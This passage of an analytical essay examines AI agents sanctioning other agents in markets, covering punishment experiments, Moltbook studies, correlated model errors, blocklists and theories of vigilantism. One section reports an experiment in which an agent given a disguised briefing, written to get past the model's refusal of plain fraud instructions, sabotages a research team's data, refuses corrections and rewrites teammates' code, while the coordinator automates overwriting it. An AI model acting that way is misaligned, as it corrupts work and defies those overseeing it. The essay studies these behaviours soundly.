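Agents also punish reliably if instructed to. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), eight Llama 3 70B agents simulated eating out in two groups and splitting the bill, which tempted each to order the expensive meal. The researchers assigned some agents to always order cheaply and punish those who didn't. "Moralists" did the same but also punished anyone who failed to punish, a rule known as a metanorm. Others ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them. After each meal,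 an agent compared its results with those of a randomly chosen agent and was more likely to copy the other agent's strategy if the other had done better.

When the model set the size of the penalty, the agents that ordered expensively until punished took over. Punishing strategies took over when a punishment took three or six times as much from its target as from the punisher. These results come from six short simulations, in which the agents punished because they were instructed to. The theory behind the simulations also predicts that punishment can keep almost any rule in place, including a harmful one.

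The comparison with Ng and Shen is still useful because there, too, the target of a punishment lost three times as much as the punisher. Punishment worked when the researchers decided in advance whom to punish, but failed when self-interested agents made that decision themselves.

### Agents as bystanders

Agents look much more punitive when they watch one stranger treat another unfairly. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents running on four models with 1,017 adults in a third-party punishment game. One player split 30 points with a second player, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer had 10 points and could spend some of them, up to 9 depending on the round, to wipe out the first player's earnings.

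All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became less equal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models reacted mostly to whether the split was equal. Their punishment rate jumped between a 15:15 split and a 16:14 split, then stayed high. The price affected them less, and GPT-3.5 even punished more as it rose. If marketplace agents behaved the same way, a seller who slightly oversold a used lens might get the same treatment as one who had no lens to sell.

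Both the models and the people also punished more when the researchers asked them to rate their feelings before deciding. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that emotion-like processes guide the models' choices, but the question may simply draw attention to the unfairness.

Punishment rates also depend on the model. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and 54 people in almost the same game. DeepSeek-V3 punished most, largely regardless of the price, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had average rates close to the human average. A small version of Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, rarely punished anyone.

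AI agents may also punish more often when others will find out. In another experiment by Cross and colleagues, GPT-4o agents watched a player keep all of his $10 and could pay $2 to take $6 from him. They did so every time until the researchers gave them varied personalities. They then punished significantly less often if nobody would find out, though many still did. Being seen to punish could benefit an agent, because agents prompted to think about their partner's character later trusted punishers with 22% more money. This reward could encourage agents to punish just to look trustworthy.

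DeepSeek-V3 behaved very differently across several of these experiments. It punished readily as a bystander, but in the public goods game it gave about 20 rewards for every punishment. The most likely reason is that the games offered different choices. The bystander knew exactly what had happened and could only punish it or accept it, whereas a player in the public goods game could encourage others with rewards and had its own earnings to protect. The buyer's agent in the camera case has an errand to finish, loses nothing by walking away, and isn't certain that the listing is fake. It would therefore probably punish the seller less often than the bystander games suggest.

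### Punishing the wrong agents

People sometimes punish those who contribute most, which economists call antisocial punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that some AI agents do this too. Groups of four agents played a public goods game for ten rounds, and each agent could pay one token to remove three from another. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

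At 1.5 billion parameters, agents received about 0.62 more units of punishment for each extra token they contributed. The figure was 0.54 at 7 billion and 0.41 at 14 billion. There was almost no relationship at 0.5 and 3 billion. At 32 billion the figure was −0.25, so agents that contributed less were punished more, which is how peer sanctions are meant to work.

The option to punish also did not raise contributions at any size. In the final round, agents with the option contributed 0.25 to 2.3 tokens less than agents without it. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens.

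When people punish high contributors, they are often taking revenge on someone who punished them, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors even in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Perhaps these models were just assigning the highest penalty to the highest number on the list.

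Teo then gave the same penalty four names: "deduction", "fee", "points" and "punishment". The name substantially changed which agents became targets, but it had no consistent effect on how much agents contributed. Agents with 14 billion parameters contributed 10.7 tokens in the final round when the penalty was called "punishment" and 5.9 when it was called "points". Agents with 7 billion parameters contributed least when it was called "punishment".

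Teo considers this a secondary finding that needs replication, partly because the targets of punishment were so unstable. The software also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded. These models are small by current standards, and the largest one penalized the right agents. But an owner who wants a cheap shopping agent may well choose a small model, and a market that lets agents punish one another would have to work even with the worst of them.

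### A saboteur on the research team

In most of these games, the wrongdoers kept tokens for themselves. The blog post *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes an experiment closer to the case of an agent with a harmful owner, because the wrongdoer was following secret orders. Six agents running on GPT-5.1-codex-mini shared a computer and a real research task. They had to generate three families of random networks, measure them and write a report, which they were told would form part of a published paper. One agent coordinated the work and assigned the other roles at random. Three agents ran simulations, one analysed the results and wrote the report, and one audited everybody's work.

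In six of the eleven runs, one agent, called F, also received a briefing that its teammates couldn't read. The briefing presented five distortions as non-negotiable scientific standards, including removing outliers on one side only and replacing phrases such as "strong effect" with "modest variation". F had orders to insist on these standards even if the coordinator objected, and to be suspicious of the other agents. The experimenter disguised the orders because the model had refused plain instructions to commit scientific fraud. F therefore served a harmful principal but showed no sign of recognising the harm.

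How well the team coped depended on F's role. When F was the analyst, it divided every measurement by the logarithm of the network's size, which shrank the results for large networks. The auditor noticed and objected that F had not documented the change. F then documented it, the auditor signed off, and the distorted results went into the report.

When F ran one of the simulations, its teammates did better. In one run, the auditor found the distortion by reading F's code before F had produced any data. The coordinator escalated its demand for a correction six times, and F refused each time. The analyst then left F's data out, and the team submitted an incomplete study.

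In another run, the coordinator wrote a script that detected and reversed F's changes. F responded with a script that "corrected" the other agents' results. The coordinator then set its script to overwrite F's whole program from a template whenever F altered it, and F tried to edit that script too. Nobody had told either agent to automate the dispute. The auditor kept a timestamped log of every change, which would have helped a human work out what had happened.

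The team did worst when F was the auditor. F used its authority to insert the distortion into everyone else's simulation code. The others removed it and F put it back, at least six times in all, and the final data came from F.

Refusing to use F's work was the mildest response that kept the distortion out, but it worked only when teammates could see the problem in the code or the raw data. It also let F block a third of the study just by not complying. The coordinator's overwriting was not a peer sanction, because the coordinator was in charge, but peers with access to each other's files could start the same kind of fight. F also attacked its teammates' code, and its briefing had presented these attacks as enforcing proper standards. A harmful owner can therefore get his agent to break the rules without telling it to, by telling it that everyone else is breaking them.

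This is a small experiment with one model and one task. A research team also has to produce something together, so its members can't switch partners as easily as a shopper can. The buyer's agent could leave the camera seller after one suspicious photo, without having to argue with his agent about standards.

### Do agents enforce norms on Moltbook?

Three studies of the first weeks of Moltbook, the social network for agents, seem to disagree about how much agents enforce norms outside the laboratory. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) concludes that agents caution one another more often when a post contains instructions. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found agents complaining about spam, even in communities that the spam had not reached. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found almost no sign that agents enforce norms.

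Manik and Wang had the smallest sample, 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments, and sorted it by keyword. They classed a post as instructional if it contained a word or phrase such as "run", "use", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. They classed a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained an expression such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Replies to instructional posts were more likely to contain such expressions than replies to other posts. Manik and Wang call the difference significant but describe no statistical test.

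Keyword counts could produce this difference even if no agent objected to anything. Posts that tell agents to run something are often about software, and replies about software are more likely to mention what is unsafe or risky. Suppose an agent posts a safer way to store passwords and another replies, "Thanks, my old method was risky." The reply could count as enforcement because it responds to an instruction and contains a warning word.

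The method can also miss real objections. Feng and colleagues quote a complaint that every other post is spam and that there are no actual conversations. The complaint contains none of the warning words that Manik and Wang give as examples, so their method would probably class it as neutral.

Feng and colleagues had much more data, with over a million posts and three million comments from 148,000 agents. They looked at reactions to spam from agents that were flooding Moltbook with machine-readable posts to create and trade a token called mbc-20. These made up 57% of all posts, with 356,389 on 9 February 2026 alone. Each carried a fixed code, so the researchers could identify the spam exactly.

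The researchers then collected 886 posts in which agents discussed the spam in communities unrelated to tokens. They classed 305 of these as complaints, 217 of them strongly worded. Some of the complaints came from third parties, since 30 of the 60 communities that discussed the spam without having received any produced at least one complaint.

Complaints made up a third of the discussion, but there were roughly 600,000 spam posts, almost 2,000 for every complaint. A complaint also doesn't affect the spammer unless other agents act on it. Some owners may have ordered the spam to collect tokens, which would make this a rare field case of agents objecting to what other agents do for their owners, but the data don't show who gave the orders.

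Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, and measured enforcement mainly through votes and arguments. Only 1,084 comments, or 0.016%, received a downvote. A classifier trained to detect arguments between comments and posts found conflict in 0.01% of cases. But agents on Moltbook barely vote at all (97.3% of comments received no upvotes either), so the lack of downvotes is weak evidence that they tolerate bad behaviour. The complaints that Feng and colleagues found were separate posts, so a count of downvotes on comments would also miss them.

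The findings of the last two studies can both be true. The 305 complaints amount to about 0.03% of the posts in their dataset, nearly as rare as a downvote. Feng and colleagues searched among agents that were already discussing the spam and found that many objected, while Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the whole network and found that objections were very rare. Neither study gives much support to the idea that agents police one another outside experiments.

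Zerhoudi and colleagues also offer a reason for the inactivity. A typical Moltbook agent downloads a checklist from the platform about every 30 minutes and works through it. Agents ignored the platform's advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step on the checklist. They might start punishing spammers just as suddenly if someone added that step, and they would then be following the judgement of whoever writes the checklist.

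## How often would peer sanctions hit the innocent and miss the guilty?

If a checklist told Moltbook's agents to punish fraudsters, most of the agents they punished could be innocent, even if each agent judged fairly well, because honest agents probably far outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose 1% of a market's 10,000 agents are fraudulent, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the honest agents. It would flag 90 guilty agents and 198 innocent ones, so only about 31% of the flagged agents would be guilty.

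These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common fraud is. In Ren and colleagues' simulated social network, 10 of the 110 agents were fraudsters. The same check would flag nine fraudsters and two innocent agents there, so 82% of the flagged agents would be guilty. Experimenters need plenty of wrongdoers to have something to observe, so their results can make accusations look more reliable than they would be in an ordinary market.

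A second check can help a great deal, but only if it doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first.

| Rule for flagging an agent | Guilty agents flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Two independent checks must agree | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Two checks must agree, but the second copies the first half the time | 86 | 101 | 46% |

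If the two checks are independent, the chance that both wrongly flag an innocent agent is 2% of 2%, or 0.04%. With copying, half of the 198 innocent agents flagged by the first check never get a separate second check. Requiring agreement also misses more guilty agents, since two independent checks catch only 81 of them.

### Do ten agents count as ten witnesses?

Two agents can make the same mistake without communicating. If they run on the same model and read the same listing, they will probably notice the same clues and draw the same conclusion. Suppose the model treats a stock photo as a sign of fraud. Every agent running on it may then suspect an honest seller who used a stock photo because his phone was broken.

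Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

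The overlap may be even greater on legal questions, which matter when an agent has to decide whether a seller broke a rule. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

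Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models adds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

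Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. In about half of the mistakes on those items, a judge saw a contradiction where people saw none, although only 16.5% of the correct answers were contradictions. Agents that check a seller's messages for inconsistencies do a similar job, so several might well accuse the same honest seller of contradicting himself.

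Newer and more accurate models don't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the market example, copying half the time amounts to a correlation of 0.5. At 0.56, only about 43% of the flagged agents would be guilty. This estimate is rough because the models were comparing responses, not looking for fraud.

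Mixing strong and weak models only partly solves the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and a mixed panel of eleven was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone.

A second check would probably help more if it used different evidence. If one agent reads the camera listing and another asks the courier whether a parcel was ever sent, the two are likely to fail for different reasons, while a tenth agent reading the same listing adds very little.

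Shared errors also concentrate the harm on the same sellers. If 20 buyers' agents each wrongly suspected a different 2% of honest sellers, nearly every honest seller could still find customers, but if they all suspected the same 2%, those sellers would have none. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with less than 1% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate, but it shows how much the models' rankings overlap.

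### How honest owners come under suspicion

An agent that correctly identifies a bad deal can still wrongly conclude that the seller's owner is harmful. In the marketplace simulation of Wang and colleagues, about 15% of deals were bad under honest instructions, compared with 33% under harmful ones. At those rates, if 1% of sellers had harmful owners and all sellers made the same number of sales, about 98% of the bad deals would come from sellers whose owners had given honest instructions.

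Several bad deals are stronger evidence than one, but even five in a row would leave only about a one in three chance that the owner was harmful. This assumes that every seller fails at the average rate for its instructions and that each deal is independent. Agents that judge others by their failures would therefore mostly punish harmless owners whose agents are unreliable.

Other errors come from missing context. The buyer's agent may not know that the seller is at work and can't photograph the serial number until the evening. Lawful conduct can also look like misconduct to someone unfamiliar with it. The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* describes a dispute in a network of independently run social media servers, whose administrators share lists of servers to block. One administrator found his server on one of the longer lists and objected that such a list risked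 harming sex-positive queer communities.

A stricter list, Gardenfence, includes a server only if six of its seven sources agree. It has just 136 entries and, according to its documentation, leaves out servers that users may want to block. The Nexus of Privacy notes that administrators' decisions aren't necessarily independent, so agreement between the sources may be weaker evidence than it appears.

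Rivals may also lie, which can make a shared record too harsh on an honest seller. The saboteurs in Ng and Shen's market, for example, based false accusations on real trades. Fear of retaliation can also make the record too lenient on a cheat who hits back. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) reports that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trader deserved it, apparently because they were afraid of getting the same in return.

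Mistakes spread when one list takes its entries from another. *Blocklist Babel* (2021), a study of open-source lists of suspect internet addresses, reports that their providers combine their own observations with feeds from third parties, and that many don't document how they relate to other providers. Someone who finds an address on three lists can't easily tell whether three sources reported it or only one. The lists also differ sharply in how often they remove entries, so a mistake that one provider corrects may remain on another's list.

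*Blocklist Babel* found that these lists generally overlap very little, though, so copying is probably not their main problem. Hernandez Ganan (2025), in *How Choice of Reputation Blocklists Affects DNS Abuse Metrics*, found the same for lists of abusive domain names and explains that each list covers only some of the abuse. Anyone who relies on a single list will therefore miss many offenders.

When an agent misbehaves without its owner's knowledge, the owner is usually the first to lose something, because the account, the deposit and the customers are his. There is a case for this, since he chose the agent, can supervise it and can buy insurance, and the buyer needs her $280 back whoever was at fault. But she can be repaid without anyone calling him a fraudster, whereas a blocklist entry labels him one even if an outsider had hijacked his agent. The agent that reported him loses nothing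 for the mistake unless some rule penalizes it.

### Blocklists for email, shops and bank customers

Email providers have used shared blocklists for decades. On one academic network in the late 2000s, four widely used lists missed between 35% and 98% of spam. Three of them rarely blocked legitimate mail, but the fourth had a false positive rate of about 10%.

Blocklists often harm innocent people because they name internet addresses rather than people. Several households may share an address, or it may pass to a new customer the next day. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, checked 151 public lists for such addresses. About 60% of the lists included at least one address that several users shared at the same time, and 53% included at least one from a range where addresses were reassigned daily. The reused addresses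 they found made up about 2% of the 2.2 million listed, but their method could detect only some of them.

Most of the shared addresses had just two detectable users, but one had 78. Entries disappeared within nine days on average, though the longest-lasting stayed for all 44 days of the longer monitoring period. Ramanathan and colleagues also surveyed 65 network operators and found that 59% used lists to block traffic directly. They describe a man who had to prove he was human on every website hosted by Cloudflare because someone sharing his address was sending spam. Cloudflare advised people in his position to get a new address, but a spammer would do the same.

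A business on a spam list can sue, but e360 Insight's case shows how hard it is to win anything. Spamhaus, a British non-profit that runs a well-known spam list, repeatedly listed addresses linked to e360, an email marketing company in Chicago. e360 sued in Illinois in 2006. Spamhaus first contested the court's jurisdiction, then withdrew its answer and accepted a default judgment. The court awarded e360 $11,715,000 and issued an injunction. FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007) reports that an appeals court upheld the default but threw out the damages and the injunction.

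The lower court then reduced the award to $27,002, according to Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011). After a second appeal, Judge Hamilton ordered a final judgment of three dollars in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the lower court found that the listing had ended e360's contracts with three customers. e360's owner had claimed losses of up to $135 million, but accounts for several of his companies showed total profits of $332,000 over five years.

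The case took five years, and liability rested on a default judgment, so the court never decided whether the listing was fair. Spamhaus (2011) calls e360's owner a spam sender. An innocent company might have won more, because e360 lost much of its evidence through its own failures in the litigation. But an innocent owner would also have to prove what a listing cost him, and he might have to sue the list's keeper in another country.

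Lists of terminated card merchants, such as Mastercard's MATCH, are closer to a market sanction. When a bank stops processing a shop's card payments because of fraud, too many disputed payments or certain other problems, it must add the shop and its main owners to MATCH. Other banks must check the list before accepting a new merchant. They may accept a listed one, but many refuse. An entry normally lasts five years, and Mastercard will usually remove it early only if the bank that made it says it was a mistake. The reasons for listing include identity theft, so the list can include someone whose identity a fraudster used, much like the owner of a hijacked agent. Mastercard doesn't publish an error rate.

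Banks also close customers' accounts because they suspect crime, and innocent customers may find it hard to learn what they are suspected of. American banks are barred from telling a customer that they have reported him to the authorities, and British law makes it an offence to tip off a suspect. In Britain, a customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but a fraud marker on the Cifas database, which banks and other firms share, can last six years unless someone successfully challenges it.

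There are few figures on how many closures were mistaken. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 American banks in 2018 and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, roughly 4% of the reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. Some of the other 96% may still have been about guilty people, since police may ignore a report about someone who is guilty. But bank staff dismissed the vast majority of the alerts without filing a report. Agents that refused service on every alert would skip this review, which protects most of the people involved.

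### How the guilty come back

A guilty owner can often escape a list more easily than an innocent one. Let V be the future profit that a seller's record is worth to him, and N the cost of getting a new identity that buyers trust as much. Let G be his extra profit from cheating, and p the chance that cheating gets him excluded. An excluded seller can either give up V or pay N and carry on, and he will choose whichever is cheaper. The threat of exclusion therefore deters him only if

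p × min(V, N) > G.

The camera dealer in the earlier example had $380 of future profit to lose and could gain an extra $260 by cheating. If he can buy a trusted account for $50, cheating is profitable even if he is certain to be caught. A new identity would have to cost more than $260 to deter him, however valuable his old one was.

Friedman and Resnick first worked out how such whitewashing harms everyone else. In their model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Each can see the other's record, but can also freely change names. If names were permanent, players could sustain almost full cooperation by punishing anyone who had cheated in the previous round. When players can change names, a cheat can return under a new one, and nobody can tell him from a genuine newcomer.

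The solution in the model is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat them, and newcomers have to put up with it until they have a record of their own. This makes starting again unattractive. If a share α of players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff is about

1 − α/(2 − α)

of what full cooperation would bring. With α at 10%, the group loses about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes. The real newcomers have done nothing wrong, so the innocent bear a cost even if nobody ever accuses them of anything.

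Charging a fee for each new name has a similar drawback, because a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed an intermediary that gives each person only one identifier per community and doesn't reveal who holds it. Members could then trust newcomers with such an identifier, since a cheat couldn't get a second one. But the intermediary has to verify that two applicants are different people, which is difficult when an owner can hide behind several companies.

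*Tempting the Agent* applies these ideas to AI agents. In its model, the decision to cheat could come from the agent or from whoever controls it, so the model fits a harmful owner better than most experiments do. A good record attracts business. In each period, the agent either earns a fee on that business or steals part of the money and starts again with a poor record.

A good record gives the agent more to lose, but it also gives it more to steal. When records change slowly and there is no deposit, a better record increases the temptation to cheat if

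θ > f/(1 − β).

Here θ is the share of money the agent can steal, f is its fee per dollar, and β is how much it values a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now. The right side is the present value of all future fees on a dollar of regular business. In the paper's standard example, the agent can steal 70 cents of each dollar and earns a fee of 6 cents. If β is 0.95, the future fees are worth $1.20, and a better record makes cheating less tempting. If β is 0.9, they are worth 60 cents, and a better record makes cheating more tempting. A fraudster could sell real cameras for months until buyers trusted him with a $5,000 lens.

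A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can remove the temptation. In one of the paper's simulations, raising the deposit towards 30% of the money handled made cheating unprofitable in every case. But honest agents also have to tie up the money, and in the model they respond by offering a worse service.

*Tempting the Agent* also found that forcing a cheat to start again under a new identity generally deters more than letting it continue under a damaged one. A restart destroys its whole track record, while a long-established agent can survive a bad review. The stronger deterrence depends on newcomers getting very little business, as in Friedman and Resnick's model. The paper has no data from real markets, and its model leaves out false accusations, so an honest agent in the model never loses its deposit or its identity.

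### Which mistake costs more?

Supporters of peer sanctions can reply that leaving fraud alone also harms innocent people. Without any check, all 100 fraudulent agents in the market example could keep taking money from buyers. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, warnings between ordinary agents prevented most of the fraud, and a rule against ever acting on suspicion would have prohibited those warnings.

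Whether a sanction is worth the risk depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let B be the loss that it prevents when the target is guilty, and H the harm that it does when the target is innocent. On average, it prevents more harm than it causes if the chance that the target is guilty is greater than

H/(H + B).

If the buyer's agent refuses to buy the camera, an honest seller loses about $20 of profit, but the buyer saves $280 if the seller is a fraudster. Refusing makes sense if the chance of fraud is above 7%, so a single check that is right 31% of the time is more than enough to justify it.

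A shared blocklist needs much better evidence. Suppose an entry costs an honest full-time dealer $20,000 in lost income and stops a fraudster from cheating ten more buyers out of $280 each. The entry would be justified only if the chance of guilt were above 88%. Two independent checks would put that chance at 95%, but if one check copied the other's result half the time, it would be far below 88%.

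If the fraudster can return under a new name after missing only two victims, the entry prevents just $560 of losses, and the required chance of guilt rises to 97%. Even the independent checks would not be enough then. The honest dealer still loses his income, and he may not want to trade under a false name.

This calculation treats a dollar lost to fraud and a dollar lost to a wrongful sanction as equally bad. Many people would give the wrongful sanction more weight, because the market's own members inflicted it on someone who had done nothing. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of sanctions, which is that fear of the list deters other owners from fraud. That benefit could be large where a new identity is expensive, but owners who can replace theirs for $50 have little to fear.

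## When does refusing to deal become vigilantism?

Even a sanction that punished only the guilty could be vigilantism, because the charge is about who has the authority to punish. Scholars define the word differently, so the same sanction can count as vigilantism under some definitions but not others.

The most widely cited definition of vigilantism, from the criminologist Les Johnston's *What Is Vigilantism?* (1996), has six required features. Participants plan their actions. They are private citizens who take part voluntarily, and together they form a kind of social movement. They use or threaten force. They react to a real, expected or alleged breach of established norms, and they aim to make themselves and others secure. Johnston does not require the act to be illegal or to punish anyone.

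Every peer sanction reacts to an alleged breach of a norm and comes from a private party, although an agent isn't a citizen and doesn't volunteer in the usual sense. The sanctions differ in the other four features.

| Sanction | Planned? | Part of a movement? | Uses force? | Aims to protect others? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing the deal | Not usually | No | No | No, only the agent's owner |
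| Warning other agents | Not usually | Only if it grows into a campaign | No | Yes |
| Reporting to a human or the platform | Not usually | No | No | Yes |
| Adding him to a shared blocklist | Yes, since someone has to set up the list | Possibly | No, but it can ruin a business | Yes |
| Fining him or seizing a deposit | Usually | No | Arguably, since it takes property | Sometimes |
| Attacking his agent or him | Usually | Only if many agents join in | Yes, if damage to computers and data counts | Sometimes |

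Only a coordinated campaign of attacks would clearly have all six features. The buyer's agent that declines the camera has two, and so does a diner who complains about a cold meal.

The force requirement is open to dispute. Chris MacDonald (2026), in *Vigilantism and the Rule of Law*, points out that economic harm can be as dangerous to the person punished as physical harm. If ruining someone's business counts as force, a shared blocklist nearly meets the whole definition. The political scientist Regina Bateson leaves force out and defines vigilantism as "the extralegal prevention, investigation, or punishment of offenses". MacDonald objects that this definition would probably cover someone who tracks a neighbour's parking violations. It might even cover the buyer's agent when it asks for a photo of the serial number, since that request is a small investigation.

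In 1974 the political scientists Jon Rosenbaum and Peter Sederberg described vigilantism as "establishment violence", in which people break the rules of an established order to defend it. On that view, an agent that hacks a fraudster's account is a vigilante, while one that declines to buy from him breaks no rule. Daniel Trottier's more recent work on digital vigilantism fits agents better because it doesn't depend on physical force. Trottier describes people who are collectively offended by someone's actions and retaliate online, mainly by exposing that person to unwanted attention. Warnings and blocklists that name a seller work similarly.

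Exposure can do serious harm when it targets the wrong person. MacDonald describes how Twitter users relied on a blurry photo and wrongly identified a man from Bethesda, Maryland, as a cyclist who had hit children in a park. Strangers threatened him, and police sent patrol cars to his neighbourhood because they thought he might be in danger. MacDonald also observes that social media mobs nearly always demand the same penalty, the loss of the culprit's job. Blocklists often ignore severity too, since they treat a seller who stole $280 the same as one who stole $280,000.

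According to MacDonald, most social scientists also treat vigilantism as impersonal, meaning that vigilantes defend a community's norms and not just their own interests. Oddly, by this standard the buyer's agent that acts only to save her $280 is further from vigilantism than an agent that shuns the seller for everyone's sake.

### Private punishment in Locke and Nozick

John Locke gave the classic defence of private punishment in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He imagined a state of nature, in which people have no government but a moral law still forbids them to harm one another. Somebody has to enforce that law, and since nobody has authority over anyone else, everybody has the right to. An offender threatens everyone's safety, so even a stranger may punish him, enough to make him regret the offence and to deter others. Locke admitted that this doctrine would seem strange.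 He replied that states punish foreigners who never accepted their laws, and challenged his critics to explain where states got that right if individuals didn't have it first.

If the camera seller lives abroad and no police force will pursue him, he and the buyer are in something like a state of nature. Under Locke's argument, any agent could then act against him, including agents he never tried to cheat. But Locke also held that people who join a political society give this power to it, as long as they can still appeal to its law for protection. Similarly, a buyer who can get a refund from the marketplace's complaints desk has much less need to punish anyone herself, even though a marketplace isn't a government.

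Locke also considered the objection that people judge badly in their own cases, because self-love makes them favour themselves and their friends, and anger and revenge make them punish others too harshly. He readily agreed that government was the remedy for this.

An agent doesn't get angry, but it is designed to take its client's side. When the buyer's agent judges the seller, it is deciding its own client's case. Agents can also punish too harshly. In the bystander games, models treated slightly unfair splits much like very unfair ones. An agent with no stake in the sale would be less partial, but it probably never saw the stock photo, and it might work for a rival dealer.

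Locke doubted that people would be much better off under a ruler who commands a multitude and judges his own case. A marketplace that earns a fee on each of the seller's sales also has an interest in the outcome.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that a person in Locke's state of nature may resist others who try to punish him by an unreliable or unfair procedure. The accused is also entitled to enough information to see that the procedure is reliable, and may defend himself until he gets it. People have to tolerate procedures that are roughly as good as the ones they prefer, because everyone's preferred procedure looks slightly too risky to somebody else, but they may forbid far riskier ones.

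An agent that fines people would have trouble passing this test. The seller can't inspect how the agent reached its verdict, and nobody has measured how often such verdicts are wrong in real markets. In the previous section's hypothetical market, a single fairly accurate check flagged more innocent agents than guilty ones. An honest seller could reasonably resist a fine based on such a check, and the marketplace could resist it on the seller's behalf.

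The guilty seller is a harder case. Nozick asks what such a person would be defending himself against if he deserves the punishment. He answers that someone who uses an unreliable procedure is in no position to know that another person deserves punishment, so he has no right to punish that person, even if the person does deserve it. Nozick compares him to someone who plays Russian roulette on another person, which imposes a risk even if the gun doesn't fire. By this reasoning, the camera seller's guilt would not excuse an agent that emptied his account on the evidence of one stock photo.

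The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* identifies a gap in this argument. Punishing someone on weak evidence may be morally wrong without violating his rights, but others are entitled to forbid it by force only if it does violate them. Nozick seems to assume the procedural right he set out to prove. This is a serious problem for a theory of how a state could arise without anyone's consent, but it matters less for a marketplace, which can ban private fines in the terms its users accept.

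Nozick is more lenient about private enforcement that people don't fear. Suppose the buyer had paid for the camera, and her agent then withheld $280 she owed the seller for something else. If the seller had cheated her, Nozick would let her keep the money, even if her agent's evidence was poor. If the seller turned out to be innocent, she could be made to compensate him in full.

He also thinks that people deserve compensation if a ban on risky enforcement puts them at a disadvantage. A marketplace that forbids agents to punish fraudsters might therefore owe its more vulnerable buyers some other protection, such as refunds. In *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, Varden (2009) argues that compensation cannot make up for infringing people's procedural rights without their consent. That objection, too, has less force in a market that people choose to join.

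### Does a refusal need a trial?

Supporters of peer sanctions can reply that the buyer's agent has not punished anybody. It took nothing from the seller, who never had a right to the buyer's $280. People decline to buy things because of the price, the colour or a bad feeling about the shop, and nobody thinks they owe the shopkeeper a hearing first. This is ordinary freedom of association, and an agent may use it on the buyer's behalf. Nozick's procedural right doesn't help the seller, since it protects him only from punishment.

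This is a good reply when an agent refuses a deal to protect its owner, but it is weaker when the agent refuses a good deal to make the seller suffer. Suppose he also owns a real lens that the agent's owner wants, and offers it at a fair price with payment through escrow. An agent worried only about fraud should accept. An agent that still refuses is probably trying to punish him over the camera. Its behaviour in such a case may be better evidence of its motive than the reasons it gives.

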